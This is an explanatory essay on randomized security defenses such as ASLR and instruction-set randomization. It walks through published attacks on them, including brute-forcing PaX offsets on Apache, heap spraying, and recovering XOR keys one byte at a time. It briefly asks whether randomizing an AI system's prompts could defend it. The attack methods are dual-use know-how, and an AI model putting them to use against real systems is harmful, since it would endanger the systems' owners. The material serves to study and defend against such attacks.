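# Moving target defense and software diversification: what randomized defenses achieve without pursuing goals

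## Randomized defenses, what they hide and how they are attacked

Moving target defense is a family of computer security techniques that keep changing a system's properties so that an attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated. Software diversification, a related approach, gives each copy or run of a program a different internal form without changing its normal behavior. Both use random numbers. In *Moving Target Techniques*, Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016) sort the techniques by the layer they change: the platform (hardware plus operating system), the runtime environment that the operating system presents to programs, the program code, the data, or the network. The best-known example, address space layout randomization (ASLR), changes the runtime environment by loading parts of a program at random places in memory. Most modern operating systems, including Windows, Linux, Android and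 iOS, include it.

### Memory errors and code reuse

A running program keeps its instructions and data in memory, where every byte has a number called its address. When the program calls a function (a reusable block of instructions), it stores a return address, the location of the instruction to run after the function finishes. It usually stores this address on the stack, a region of memory that also holds the function's temporary data.

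Languages such as C do not check whether incoming data fits the space set aside for it. If a program reserves 100 bytes for a name and copies in 200, the surplus overwrites adjacent memory, which is called a buffer overflow. With input of the right length, an attacker can replace the return address so that the function returns to a location the attacker chose. In the simplest version, the input itself contains machine instructions and the forged address points to them. *SoK*, a survey of automated software diversity by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, lists three requirements for this kind of code injection: a memory error, a region of memory that is both writable and executable, and a way to direct the processor to the new bytes.

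Operating systems adopted a rule called W^X ("write xor execute"), which Windows implements as Data Execution Prevention. Under this rule, a page of memory can be writable or executable but never both, so bytes that arrive as input cannot run as code. The rule barely slows programs, and Larsen and colleagues credit it with stopping most code injection.

Attackers turned to code already in memory. In a return-to-libc attack, the forged address points to an existing function in the C standard library, a collection of routines that most programs load. One of those routines runs system commands, which is enough for many attackers. Return-oriented programming chains together short fragments of the program's own code, called gadgets, and a large program contains enough of them to express any computation. Code reuse is older than the general form of W^X. By 1998 hackers were using it against an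 earlier Linux patch that made only the stack non-executable, and the security site isopenbsdsecu.re dates the first public return-oriented exploit on x86 processors to May 2000. The PaX project, a set of security patches for Linux, released its non-executable pages that October.

To run injected code or reuse existing code, an attacker has to know the address of the injected bytes or of the useful function or gadget, and ASLR hides these addresses.

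### One exploit for every copy

Attackers used to know these addresses because every copy of a program was the same. Anyone could obtain the software that a victim ran and measure the distances between locations in it. An exploit that worked on the attacker's copy would then work on every other copy.

Security researchers call a population of computers that mostly run the same software a monoculture, after the farming practice. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) used the idea in *CyberInsecurity*, a report on the dominance of Microsoft's products, to explain why the Nimda and Slammer worms spread so fast. The worms "did not have to guess much" because nearly all the computers had the same vulnerabilities. The report also distinguished redundancy from diversification. A spare machine protects against a random fault, but if it has the same flaw as the original, a single attack can compromise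 both machines if it reaches them.

Geer and colleagues wanted more than one brand of operating system, but the industry adopted something cheaper. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would randomize its own code layout. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) compared this plan with Geer's warning of three years before. Everyone could keep running the same product, with the copies differing only in details that ordinary users never see.

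By then that idea was more than a decade old. Cohen (1993), in *Operating system protection through program evolution*, proposed automatically producing many equivalent versions of a program. According to University of Auckland lecture slides of the same title, Cohen considered versions equivalent if identical input sequences produced identical output sequences. The slides also attribute the proposal to his view that attacks succeed in large part because attack is dynamic and defense is static.

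Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) argued in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* for randomizing the properties of a program that the programming language leaves arbitrary, such as the exact position of a variable in memory. In practice, compilers set these properties the same way every time. Exploits usually depend on such details and correct programs do not, so randomizing them can disrupt an attack without harming the program.

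Their modified C compiler added a random amount of padding, from 8 to 64 bytes in steps of 8, to every stack allocation larger than 16 bytes. They tested it on one attack, a published buffer overflow exploit against the Linux print command, lpr, that had given the attacker a command prompt with full administrator rights. The padding broke the exploit. Programs compiled this way used roughly 10 to 15 percent more stack space, and the two that the team timed ran at about the same speed as before.

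This is thin evidence. The exploit was an existing script whose author knew nothing of the padding, so the test did not involve an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. There were also only eight possible paddings, which an attacker could try in a few attempts. That is three bits of entropy, a measure of the attacker's uncertainty about the random value (n bits means 2^n equally likely values). Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that the attack code was still at a predictable address, since the padding disrupted the overflow but did not move the code it jumped to.

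PaX implemented the idea in software that people could install. Its ASLR dates from July 2001, according to PaX Team's *20 Years of PaX* (2012), which describes it as a stopgap. Many histories give 2000, the year PaX introduced non-executable pages. When a program starts, PaX adds a random offset to each of three areas: the program with its static data, the area that holds the shared libraries, and the stack. On 32-bit Intel machines, the first two offsets had 16 bits of entropy and the stack had 24. The layout inside each area doesn't change, which keeps overhead low but means that a single leaked code pointer reveals the position of everything else in its area (Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz, 2014).

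According to PaX's own design notes, even with both non-executable pages and full ASLR in place, an attack still works every time if it needs no addresses or if another bug lets the attacker read them. Only an attacker who needs addresses and cannot read them has to guess and risk failure.

### A service, a key and a transformation

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, by Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, models these defenses in a way that covers far more than memory addresses. A defender wants to run a service S, which has a flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. The defender draws a secret random key k and runs a transformed version of the service, T_k(S). For ASLR, the key is the set of offsets. For instruction-set randomization (ISR), which encodes a program's instructions so that foreign code does not run, the key is the random mask used to encode them.

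The transformation has to meet two requirements:

- For every legitimate input x, T_k(S) responds in essentially the same way as S.
- For every attack input a in some class A, S falls to the attacker but T_k(S) does something harmless.

"Harmless" usually means that the program crashes. Evans and colleagues count a crash as a success for the defense because a crashed server discloses no confidential data. A crash is a less satisfactory outcome for a service that has to stay up.

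An attacker who learns k can build a new exploit, a_k, that works against the transformed service as well as the old one worked against S. The defense therefore holds only while every exploit the attacker has falls into class A and the attacker has not learned enough about k. If the key has N bits of entropy and the attacker must guess all of it blind, one attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^N. For the 16 bits of PaX's library offset, that is 1 in 65,536.

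The defender can also re-randomize, drawing a new key while the service is running. An exploit built for the old key then fails, even if the attacker had guessed that key correctly. The benefit depends on which route the attacker takes, and Evans and colleagues distinguish five.

| Route | How it works | Example | What a new key gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | The attack depends on nothing that the defense randomizes | A malicious database command (SQL injection) works on a web server whatever its memory layout | Nothing |
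| Deputy | The program itself applies the transformation to the attacker's data | The routine that encodes a program's instructions with the secret key also encodes the attacker's | Nothing |
| Brute force and entropy reduction | The attacker tries key after key, or builds an exploit that works for many keys at once | A web page fills the browser's memory with copies of the attack code, so that a jump to a random address probably hits one | At most a doubling of the expected attack time |
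| Probing | The attacker sends requests whose only purpose is to reveal the layout | A faulty copy routine returns too much memory, including an address | Protection only if the key changes between the probe and the exploit |
| Incremental | The attacker learns the key one fragment at a time | The attacker guesses one byte of an ISR key, confirms it and moves on to the next | Possibly a great deal |

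No amount of entropy can stop attacks that circumvent the randomization. Forrest and colleagues had already conceded that many exploitable holes lie entirely within the behavior the programming language defines, so a transformation that preserves correct behavior also preserves these holes.

An attacker can also use a random value without learning it. Suppose a program stores the address of one function and the attacker wants it to point to a nearby function instead. Overwriting only the last byte of the address can be enough, because the randomized part stays unchanged and the distance between the two functions is fixed. Evans and colleagues call this a partial overwrite and treat it as related to the deputy attack, except that it uses the program's existing data rather than its code.

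Brute force works when N is small, and in 2004 it defeated PaX on a web server in under four minutes on average. Entropy reduction makes N smaller. The classic method puts a run of instructions that do nothing in front of the attack code, so that a jump to any of them leads to the attack code. A run of 127 one-byte instructions gives 128 acceptable landing points instead of one, which removes up to 7 bits of entropy.

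Changing the key after every failed guess only about doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs, which is equivalent to adding one bit to the key. With a fixed key, the attacker can rule out each wrong value and on average finds the right one after trying about half the possible values. If the key changes every time, failed guesses rule nothing out, and the average rises to the total number of possible values. The PaX notes on ASLR give the chance of guessing an N-bit key within x attempts as x/2^N if the key is fixed and 1 − (1 − 2^−N)^x if it changes. With 8 bits and 256 attempts, the attacker is certain to guess a fixed key and has a 63 percent chance of guessing a changing one.

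Probing changes the odds much more, because an information leak (any channel that reveals part of the key or of the layout it produced) can expose the whole secret at once. Besides bugs that print memory, Larsen and colleagues include side channels, through which an attacker infers a program's internal state from outside, typically by timing it. Software can turn a leaked address into a finished exploit automatically, so the defender has about two network round trips to change the key. Evans and colleagues see the best case for re-randomization against incremental attackers, who need many successful probes before the exploit is ready and lose all their progress if the key changes partway through.

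### From a random draw to a learning defender

Once running, a randomized defense pursues no goals. It draws a random number and applies a fixed transformation, with no model of the opponent, no prediction and no planning. The odds of drawing any particular key don't depend on who is attacking, or on whether anyone is. The people who build these defenses do have goals and know a good deal about attackers. Forrest and colleagues, for example, advised putting the randomness where it would most disrupt known methods of intrusion.

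The simplest grade is a single random draw, made when someone compiles, installs or starts the program, as in PaX's ASLR. A timed redraw repeats the draw on a schedule that, like the single draw, doesn't depend on what the attacker does. Evans and colleagues report changing ISR keys every 100 milliseconds, which increased running time by an average of 14 percent.

An event-triggered redraw replaces the key after an event such as a crash or a monitor flagging a suspicious message. This makes the defense adaptive in the broad sense that it changes in response to what the attacker does. But the response follows a rule that someone wrote in advance, the rule stays the same however often it fails, and the new key is as random as the old one. A careful attacker can look for a probe that never sets off the trigger, so Evans and colleagues favor combining event-triggered redraws with timed ones.

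A learning defender changes the rule itself in response to what has happened. O'Reilly (2020) compares attacks that flood a network with traffic to an evolving species. Attackers drop the tactics that fail and modify the ones that work, and the defenses adapt before they meet the next generation. Some systems combine randomization with adaptation. The Helix Metamorphic Shield of Le Goues, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues keeps shifting what an attacker can reach, and it also uses evolutionary search to repair the program's flaws. Repair removes a flaw that a new random key would only hide again.

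The same question arises for a static AI system, whose weights and rules do not change in response to its opponents during deployment. Its operators can still randomize its inputs, prompts, settings or choice of model. This surface randomization leaves the system's learned behavior, including its flaws, unchanged. When can it replace an adaptive defense against an opponent who can probe, learn and try again? Where it can, could bounded AI services with no goals of their own be a sufficient defense?

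## Address randomization on a web server and the 216-second attack

An address on a 32-bit machine can take about 4.3 billion values, but PaX could shift a program's libraries to only 65,536 different positions. A library has to start at the beginning of a 4,096-byte memory page, which fixes the lowest 12 bits of its starting address. PaX also kept the top 4 bits fixed, because changing them would break up the address space and leave no room for programs that need one very large block. That leaves 16 bits, bits 12 to 27, according to the PaX notes on this feature. The main program has the same limits. The stack can start at any multiple of 16 bytes, not just at a page boundary, which gives it 24 bits.

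PaX randomizes the offsets separately, so an attacker who needs one address in the libraries and another on the stack may have to guess 16 + 24 = 40 bits at once. The attack that made PaX's weakness famous needed only the library offset.

### Finding one offset

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked the Apache web server on a Linux machine with ASLR and W^X turned on. Their version of Apache had no known buffer overflow, so they added one in a 64-byte buffer, modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle add-on for Apache.

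Each guess was a single web request that overflowed the buffer and replaced the return address with a guess at the location of usleep, a C library function that pauses a program. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the request and closed the connection at once, while a right one paused the process and left the connection hanging for 16 seconds. The attacker could therefore check each guess just by timing the connection.

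Apache handles requests with a pool of child processes, which a parent process creates by copying itself (a fork). Each copy has the same memory layout as the parent. When a wrong guess crashed a child, the parent forked a replacement with the same offset, so the attacker could rule out that value and try the next.

The address of usleep revealed the library offset, and therefore the location of every other function in the library. A second overflow called the function that runs system commands, which gave the attacker a remote command prompt. That function needs the address of the command's text, which was in the buffer on the stack, at an address randomized by 24 bits. But Apache had already stored a pointer to the buffer a little higher up the stack. PaX moves the stack as a block without rearranging its contents, so the attacker knew how far away the pointer was and could use it without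 learning its value.

The researchers ran the attack ten times over a 100-megabit local network. It took 216 seconds on average, and individual runs ranged from 29 to 810 seconds. An average search needs 32,768 guesses, which implies a rate of roughly 150 guesses a second, at about 200 bytes of traffic each. At that rate, trying all 65,536 offsets takes a little over seven minutes, but the slowest run lasted thirteen and a half. Either it ran at about half the speed or it missed the right offset and had to start again. Ten runs are enough to show that the attack takes minutes, but they give only a rough idea of the spread. Apache's limit on simultaneous child processes, which the team left at the default of 150, was the bottleneck.

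### Why a new layout for every guess adds only one bit

Shacham and colleagues proved that giving the server a new random offset before every guess would only double the attacker's expected work, compared with keeping the same offset.

With n random bits and a fixed offset, the attacker works down a list of 2^n values. The chance of succeeding on exactly the t-th guess is 1/2^n for every t, and the expected number of guesses is

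(1 + 2 + … + 2^n) / 2^n = (2^n + 1) / 2 ≈ 2^(n−1)

If the offset changes before every guess, each guess succeeds with probability p = 1/2^n, regardless of earlier guesses. The expected number of guesses E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, because the attacker always makes one guess and, with probability 1 − p, fails and starts over. Solving this gives E = 1/p = 2^n.

That is twice the figure for a fixed offset, or one extra bit. Changing the layout more than once between two guesses gains nothing, so no faster schedule can improve on this. Against Apache, the expected number of guesses rises from 32,768 to 65,536. At 150 guesses a second, the times are:

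| Random bits | Average time, fixed layout | Average time, new layout for every guess |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| 20 | 58 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| 28 | 10 days | 21 days |
| 40 | 116 years | 232 years |

A 32-bit machine could randomize at most 20 bits of an address without major changes to its memory system, because page alignment takes up the other 12. Shuffling the functions inside the library wouldn't have stopped this attack either, because the attacker needed only the function that runs commands and could have searched for it directly. Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines the only benefit of PaX-style randomization was to slow worms down a little.

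### The dispute over crash watchers

An average search crashed more than 30,000 processes in under four minutes, which should be easy to detect. The PaX design notes had recommended combining ASLR with a mechanism that detects and reacts to crashes, although PaX didn't include one. Shacham and colleagues called such a mechanism a watcher and argued that all its possible reactions were bad.

A watcher that alerts an administrator is too slow, because nobody can diagnose an attack and respond in 216 seconds. One that shuts the server down lets anyone who can trigger the crash take the site offline. The paper cites reports from 2000 that downtime cost Amazon about $180,000 an hour. A watcher could tolerate a few crashes, but then the attacker can stay under its limit. If it acts after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and finish the search in two and a half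 days on average. Blocking the sender's network address fails against a botnet, a collection of hijacked computers, because each guess can come from a different machine.

Shacham and colleagues also doubted that anyone under time pressure could tell an exploitable bug from one that only crashes the server. In 2002, Apache's developers maintained for several days that, on 32-bit systems, a bug could do no more than crash a process, and then a working exploit appeared.

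The paper drew objections the same week on Dailydave, a security mailing list. pageexec (2004), the pseudonymous author of PaX, wrote that it contained "some glaring mistakes" but was generally a good overview. Brad Spengler, who develops the grsecurity patches for Linux security, which include PaX, was much harsher. Eren (2004) quoted Spengler's message in a reply and added that exploit writers had been using the usleep trick for four years.

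Spengler objected that the test conditions favored the attacker. The two machines shared a local network, where connection delays are about a hundredth of those on the internet. Apache accepted 150 simultaneous connections, which other server programs would not. Apache's stack also happened to contain a pointer that saved the attacker from guessing another 24 bits. Spengler thought the paper drew a general conclusion about ASLR from one technique used against one bug.

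The network affects how long each guess takes but not how many the attacker needs. Even if every guess took a hundred times as long, the attack would take six hours instead of 216 seconds. The lucky pointer matters more, because without it an attacker who had to guess both offsets together would face a 40-bit search, which is impractical. Shacham and colleagues put the search at 25 bits if the attacker can find one offset first and then the other. At 150 guesses a second, that takes about 31 hours on average, which is still feasible against a server that nobody is watching.

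The watcher therefore mattered, and Spengler's arguments about it were stronger on several points. A sensible watcher would react after fewer than five crashes over a long period, not after thousands. Spengler doubted that anyone would use a botnet of 100,000 machines to attack one server by guessing. PaX could also save the memory of each crashed process, so every failed guess gave the administrator evidence that could expose the attacker's secret bug. On downtime, Spengler asked whether Amazon would rather lose an hour of business or 100,000 credit card numbers.

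Cloppert (2006), in *Address Space Randomization*, tested the idea with a 58-line Perl program that read PaX's reports in the system log and had the firewall block the sender. In ten tests, the block took effect an average of 0.54 seconds after the attack's first packet. Cloppert calculated that in that time an attacker could try 17 of the 65,536 possibilities over a 1.5-megabit line, or 1,145 over a local network. This is good evidence that the defense works against a lone attacker, but Cloppert conceded that a massively parallel attack might still get through. The test exploit also injected code, which PaX reports as an attempt to execute data, whereas a wrong guess in a return-to-libc attack can look like an ordinary crash.

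Grsecurity ran into the same difficulty with its own countermeasure. Once a child process has died suspiciously, the server's parent process has to wait 30 seconds before each new fork, according to grsecurity's help text, as reproduced in a message on a Gentoo mailing list. At one guess every 30 seconds, a 16-bit search takes 11 days on average. But a 2010 message on another Gentoo list noted that ordinary segmentation faults, the usual result of a jump to a bad address, did not trigger the delay. In a message in grsecurity's *GRKERNSEC_BRUTE and ret2libc* thread, Spengler said that users could add these faults as triggers if everything their servers ran was free of bugs, which is rarely the case.

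*Handling brute force attacks in the kernel* (Edge, 2021) describes Brute, a later proposed Linux module that monitors groups of processes with the same memory layout. Once a group has crashed five times, Brute kills it if the average gap between crashes falls below 30 seconds. It also kills any group that reaches 200 crashes, however slowly they come. Two hundred guesses cover 0.3 percent of PaX's 16-bit range, so a patient attacker would almost certainly fail. *Exploiting Linux and PaX ASLR's weaknesses on 32- and 64-bit systems* (Marco, 2016) reports that standard 32-bit Linux had only 8 bits. With that range, 200 guesses would find the right offset 78 percent of the time. A monitor like Brute also can't prevent denial of service, because killing the processes interrupts the service.

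### How much entropy current systems have

Shacham and colleagues thought the most promising solution was to move to 64-bit machines, where they expected at least 40 random bits, but common Intel-type processors allow at most 35. Ordinary programs on these processors can use 47 bits of an address, and page alignment fixes 12 of them. Linux normally randomizes 28 bits for its libraries.

Even so, randomization protects 64-bit systems much better than 32-bit ones. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) describes a flaw in OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program, that let an outsider take full control of the machine. On 32-bit Debian Linux, the attacker had to win a timing race, which took about 10,000 tries, or 3 to 4 hours. ASLR raised that to between 6 and 8 hours because it added only one bit of randomness, so the team guessed the C library's address correctly half the time. Qualys said the attack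 was much harder on 64-bit systems because ASLR is stronger there, and nobody had demonstrated it on them when OpenSSH announced the flaw that July.

The 8 random bits had fallen to one or none partly because of a change meant to make Linux faster. Since version 5.18, the kernel has placed files of 2 megabytes or more on 2-megabyte boundaries, so that the processor can treat each 2-megabyte stretch as one large page. This fixes the lowest 21 bits of the address instead of the lowest 12, which removes 9 random bits. The C library on some distributions had recently grown past 2 megabytes, and zolutal found in *ASLRn't* that the randomness of its address in 64-bit programs fell from 28 bits to 19. The 32-bit programs had only 8 random bits to begin with, and on zolutal's machine their C library loaded at the same address every time. Ubuntu's bug tracker on Launchpad records a proposal to raise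 the 32-bit setting from 8 bits to the maximum of 16, with a warning that this might break programs that need a lot of memory.

In *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024), Binosi, Barzasi and colleagues measured the entropy of address randomization on three desktop systems by recording where programs and their data landed in memory over millions of runs. They had to restart a Mac 5,500 times because macOS moves its libraries only when the computer boots. Windows 11 also moves its libraries only at boot, along with the main program.

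| System | Main program, bits | Shared libraries, bits | Average time to guess the library address at 300 tries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.17 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 19 days |
| Linux 6.4, libraries of 2 MB or more | 28.8 | 19.0 | 30 minutes |
| Windows 11 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 14 minutes |
| macOS 13.4 on an M1 processor | 11.6 | 15.6 | 1.4 minutes |

The times follow from the formulas above. An attacker needs 2^n guesses on Linux, which draws a new layout whenever a program starts, and half as many on Windows and macOS, where the library address stays the same until the next boot. Programs on the same Windows or macOS machine also share the library addresses, so an attacker who can run any program there can look them up instead of guessing.

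The rate of 300 tries a second is an assumption. Binosi and colleagues observed between 30 and 500 on one core of consumer hardware, and a remote attacker may manage far fewer. They tested the Linux figure with a real attack, using an old flaw in sudo, the Linux command for running programs with administrator rights. Each attempt restarted sudo with a new layout, so the experiment also tested the 2^n formula, which predicts 524,288 attempts for 19 bits. Over 500 runs, the attack took an average of 555,765 attempts at 283 a second, or 32 minutes and 44 seconds. With eight copies running in parallel, the first succeeded after about four minutes.

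Binosi and colleagues recommend at least 24 bits of randomness for the main program and the libraries. Only the older Linux kernel in the table meets that standard for both, and later versions lost this advantage through a change unrelated to security.

### Heap spraying

These times assume that only one position in memory works for the attack. If an attacker can fill m of the 2^n possible positions with copies of the same data, a guess succeeds with probability m/2^n, and the effective entropy falls from n to n − log2(m) bits. For example, filling a quarter of the positions leaves 2 bits, whatever the value of n.

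Attackers most often do this on the heap, where a program stores data it creates while running, and the technique is called heap spraying. Web browsers are the natural target because they run JavaScript from any page the user visits, so a malicious page can create as many objects as the attacker wants. Scarybeastsecurity (2012) observed that in a 32-bit browser on a computer with plenty of memory, a spray could easily fill most of the address space. Evans and colleagues say that a well-made spray often succeeds on the first attempt.

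W^X prevents the sprayed bytes from running as code, but they can still serve as data that the program uses without checking, such as a forged chain of return addresses. The PaX notes had already covered this possibility, estimating that an attacker would have to send 256 megabytes to cancel all the randomness of a memory area on a 32-bit machine, more than many programs would accept.

A spray can work in a 64-bit address space without filling it, which would be much harder. A 2023 flaw in the Linux program loader, known as Looney Tunables, let a local user redirect a pointer to the text that specifies where to find libraries. The attacker could supply that text in the environment variables, which are settings the user passes to a program when starting it. The position of these variables had 24.5 bits of entropy, so guessing it exactly would take nearly 24 million attempts. Linux allows up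 to 6 megabytes of these settings, and by filling that space with copies of the text, the attacker improved the odds to 1 in 4,096, equivalent to 12 bits of entropy. Binosi and colleagues calculate that the attack takes about 14 seconds at 300 tries a second.

*Oreo* (2024) puts the entropy of an ordinary 64-bit Linux program at 28 bits. Even if all 28 bits are intact and the attacker can't spray, a server that forks may let the attacker confirm an address one byte at a time. An attacker who can read the layout doesn't have to guess, and *Oreo* puts the entropy at 0 against an attacker who uses known side channels in the processor.

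## Instruction-set randomization and guessing a key piece by piece

Instruction-set randomization (ISR) hides how a program's instructions are encoded, while address randomization hides where they are. Under ISR, an attacker may know exactly where injected code will land and still be unable to make it run. ISR keys were much longer than the 16 bits PaX used to randomize library addresses. The shortest had 32 bits, which would take more than five months to search on average at the Apache attack's rate of 150 guesses a second. In 2005, researchers recovered enough of a much longer key in about six minutes because they could check their guesses one byte at a time.

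### Encoding instructions with a key

Most ISR designs use XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Applying the same key twice restores the original. On Intel processors, for example, the instruction that returns from a function is a single byte:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Return instruction | 11000011 |
| Key byte | 01011010 |
| Encoded instruction, as stored in memory | 10011001 |

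Just before the instruction runs, the system XORs the stored byte with the key byte and gets 11000011 back. An attacker who doesn't know about the key injects the ordinary return instruction, 11000011. The system XORs that too and gets 10011001, an unrelated arithmetic instruction.

Kc, Keromytis and Prevelakis (2003), in *Countering Code-Injection Attacks With Instruction-Set Randomization*, proposed having the processor do the decoding. The operating system would copy each program's 32-bit key from its file header into a special register that programs could not read. As an alternative to XOR, they suggested shuffling the 32 bits of each instruction into a secret order, which allows 32!, or about 2^118, keys. No processor had such a register, so they tested the idea on an emulator, a program that imitates a processor. A file-transfer server took about a third longer than on the real machine,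 but a program that only did arithmetic took 93 seconds instead of 0.3.

The other early design, RISE, ran on ordinary computers and needed no changes to the operating system. Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues (2003), in *Randomized instruction set emulation to disrupt binary code injection attacks*, used an existing emulator that encodes a program while loading it and decodes each instruction as it runs. Their first version repeated one key throughout the program, while the later version by default gives every byte of code its own random key byte.

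Injected code decoded with the wrong key becomes a string of random bytes, and many random bytes are valid instructions on Intel processors. To see what such code does, Barrantes and colleagues ran 10,000 randomly scrambled copies of an exploit that normally opens a command prompt. None of the copies opened one. About 97.8 percent crashed, 1.9 percent returned to the program that had called them, and 0.3 percent got stuck in a loop.

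In *Randomized Instruction Set Emulation*, the longer journal version, Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues tested RISE against 15 real exploits and 20 synthetic ones. All 35 worked without RISE and failed with it. The real attacks they ran repeatedly lasted two or three instructions on average before crashing. Apache took between 5 percent and almost three times longer to answer requests, depending on the size of the files it served. Short jobs slowed down more, and typesetting the paper took about 16 times as long.

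These tests have the same weakness as the 1997 test of stack padding, because none of the 35 exploits was written with ISR in mind.

### Secret suffixes for database commands

The same idea works for any language in which an attacker can inject commands. Kc and colleagues also modified the interpreter for Perl, a scripting language, so that it accepted only keywords followed by a secret nine-digit number. Boyd and Keromytis (2004) did the same for SQL, the database query language, in *SQLrand*.

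Many websites build database queries by inserting a visitor's text into a template. A login page might ask the database for a record with a given name and password. If the site doesn't check the input, a visitor can type a quotation mark that ends the name early, followed by "or 1=1". That condition is always true, so the database returns a record and the site lets the visitor in without a valid password.

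SQLrand adds a secret number to every keyword in the site's templates. If the number is 123, "select" becomes "select123". A proxy between the website and the database recognizes only keywords with the right suffix, removes the suffix and passes the query on. An "or" that a visitor injects has no suffix, so the query fails to parse and never reaches the database. Some defenses for language models similarly mark the trusted parts of a prompt with secret delimiters.

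The proxy added 0.18 to 0.32 milliseconds to a query on average, and 6.5 milliseconds at worst. It also blocked a known attack on phpBB, an online forum program. But when a query returned no results, phpBB showed the user the query, including the secret suffix. An attacker who saw that page would have learned the whole key at once. Boyd and Keromytis concluded that randomization still requires good coding practices, even though the defense was meant to protect badly written sites.

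### Confirming one byte at a time

The designers of ISR had seen that an attacker might not need to guess the whole key at once. Kc and colleagues warned that someone might attack a long XOR key "in a piece-meal fashion", and planned to investigate. Barrantes and colleagues argued that the attacker's work grows exponentially with the length of the shortest piece of code that has an externally visible effect. They were optimistic because most attack code was dozens of bytes long, but conceded that a flaw exploitable with a single one-byte instruction would make RISE vulnerable.

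Sovarel, Evans and Paul (2005), in *Where's the FEEB?*, found that one injected byte was enough to test a guess, although a useful attack needs many more. Their target server had a buffer overflow and forked a new process with the same key for each connection. The attacker injects one byte and redirects the program to it. With the key byte in the table above, only 10011001 decodes to the return instruction. If the attacker sends that value, the program keeps running long enough to send its usual closing message. Most other values crash the process and close the connection early.

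The attacker therefore needs at most 256 tries to find the right value. XORing it with the known return instruction gives the key byte, and the attacker moves on to the next position.

This one-byte probe leaves the stack misaligned, so the process soon crashes even after a right guess. The probe works only if the server sends something recognizable before crashing, which Sovarel and colleagues thought was rare. Their more general probe is a two-byte instruction that jumps to itself. A right guess puts the process into an endless loop, and the attacker sees a connection that stays open without a reply. The attacker has to guess the first two key bytes together, which can take up to 65,536 guesses. After that, the attacker can guess one byte at a time, because each new probe covers one known key byte and one unknown one.

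Some wrong guesses look right because they decode to other instructions with the same visible effect. The attacker can rule these out with follow-up probes, and some of these wrong guesses speed up the search. Intel processors have 16 short conditional jumps, arranged in opposite pairs such as "jump if zero" and "jump if not zero". The two jumps in a pair differ only in their last bit, and in any program state, one of the two will jump. An attacker who tries every value of the first four bits with both values of the last bit will therefore find a working jump within 32 guesses. A few more guesses determine the remaining bits. On average, this takes fewer than 24 guesses per key byte instead of about 128.

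To run a worm, an attacker could need to know thousands of key bytes, because the worm's code includes the code that breaks the next server's key. Sovarel and colleagues avoided this with a virtual machine 98 bytes long. It copies 22 bytes of the worm at a time into a space whose key bytes the attacker already knows, runs them, and fetches the next piece. With two spare bytes for values that the attack cannot send, 100 key bytes are enough for a worm of any length.

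Finding 100 key bytes took just over six minutes on average with the two-byte probe and less than two minutes with the one-byte probe. Finding 4,096 bytes took less than an hour.

The conditions favored the attacker. Sovarel and colleagues wrote the vulnerable server themselves and turned off address randomization. They also had to modify RISE, because the original creates a key byte for a stack address only when a process first tries to run code there. Each forked process therefore made its own key bytes, and an attacker couldn't use what they learned from one process against the next. The experiment is strong evidence against XOR keys that many processes share, but it did not break RISE as originally designed. The 32-bit repeating key looks worst, because an attacker who learns four bytes has the whole key.

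### Adding guesses instead of multiplying them

Suppose a key has b fragments, each with s possible values. An attacker who must get the whole key right at once faces s^b possibilities. One who can confirm each fragment separately needs at most s guesses for the first, s for the second and so on, or b·s in total. For a four-byte key, b = 4 and s = 256:

- All at once: 256^4 = 4,294,967,296 possibilities
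- One byte at a time: 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses at most, and 514 on average

Each extra byte multiplies the maximum number of guesses by 256 if an attacker must guess the whole key at once, but adds only 256 if the attacker can confirm each byte separately. A 100-byte key has 800 bits of entropy, yet guessing it byte by byte takes at most 25,600 guesses.

A new key is worth much more against this attacker than against one who guesses blindly. In the model of Evans and colleagues, the defender draws a new key after every m probes, and the attacker has to start again. To win a round, the attacker needs four right guesses, one for each byte, within m probes. If m is 256 or less, every choice of four positions among the m probes corresponds to exactly one key that the attacker would find in time. There are C(m,4) such choices, where C(m,4) is the number of ways to pick 4 things out of m, and 256^4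 equally likely keys. With a new key every 100 probes, the chance of success in each round is

C(100,4) / 256^4 = 3,921,225 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.0009

After j rounds the attacker has succeeded with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0009)^j. This reaches 90 percent after about 2,500 rounds, or 250,000 probes. The other rows below use the same calculation, and the times assume 150 probes a second.

| New key after | Chance of success per round | Probes for a 90% chance | Time |
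|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Certain within 1,024 probes | About 700 | 5 seconds |
| 100 probes | 1 in 1,095 | 250,000 | 28 minutes |
| 50 probes | 1 in 18,649 | 2.1 million | 4 hours |
| 25 probes | 1 in 340,000 | 20 million | 1.5 days |
| 4 probes | 1 in 4.3 billion | 40 billion | 8 years |

Changing the key every 100 probes raises the average number of probes needed to guess it one byte at a time from 514 to about 110,000, a factor of more than 200. Against brute force, changing the key raises the average by a factor of two at most. If the key changes every four probes, an incremental attacker has to guess all four bytes correctly in a row, which is as hard as guessing the whole key.

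Evans and colleagues judged that changing the key every 50 or 100 probes is ineffective, and the times in the table support this for a key this short. Their system could change keys every 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for only 15 probes at this speed. The attacker would then need more than eight days to reach a 90 percent chance of success. A longer key helps the defender far more. Finding 100 bytes takes more than 2,000 probes even with the conditional-jump trick, so an attacker would almost never finish in time if the key changed every 1,000 probes.

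The defender can also change the key whenever a process crashes, as Sovarel and colleagues suggested. Almost every wrong guess causes a crash, so the attacker could rarely build on earlier correct guesses. But anyone who can crash a process can then force the server to keep restarting.

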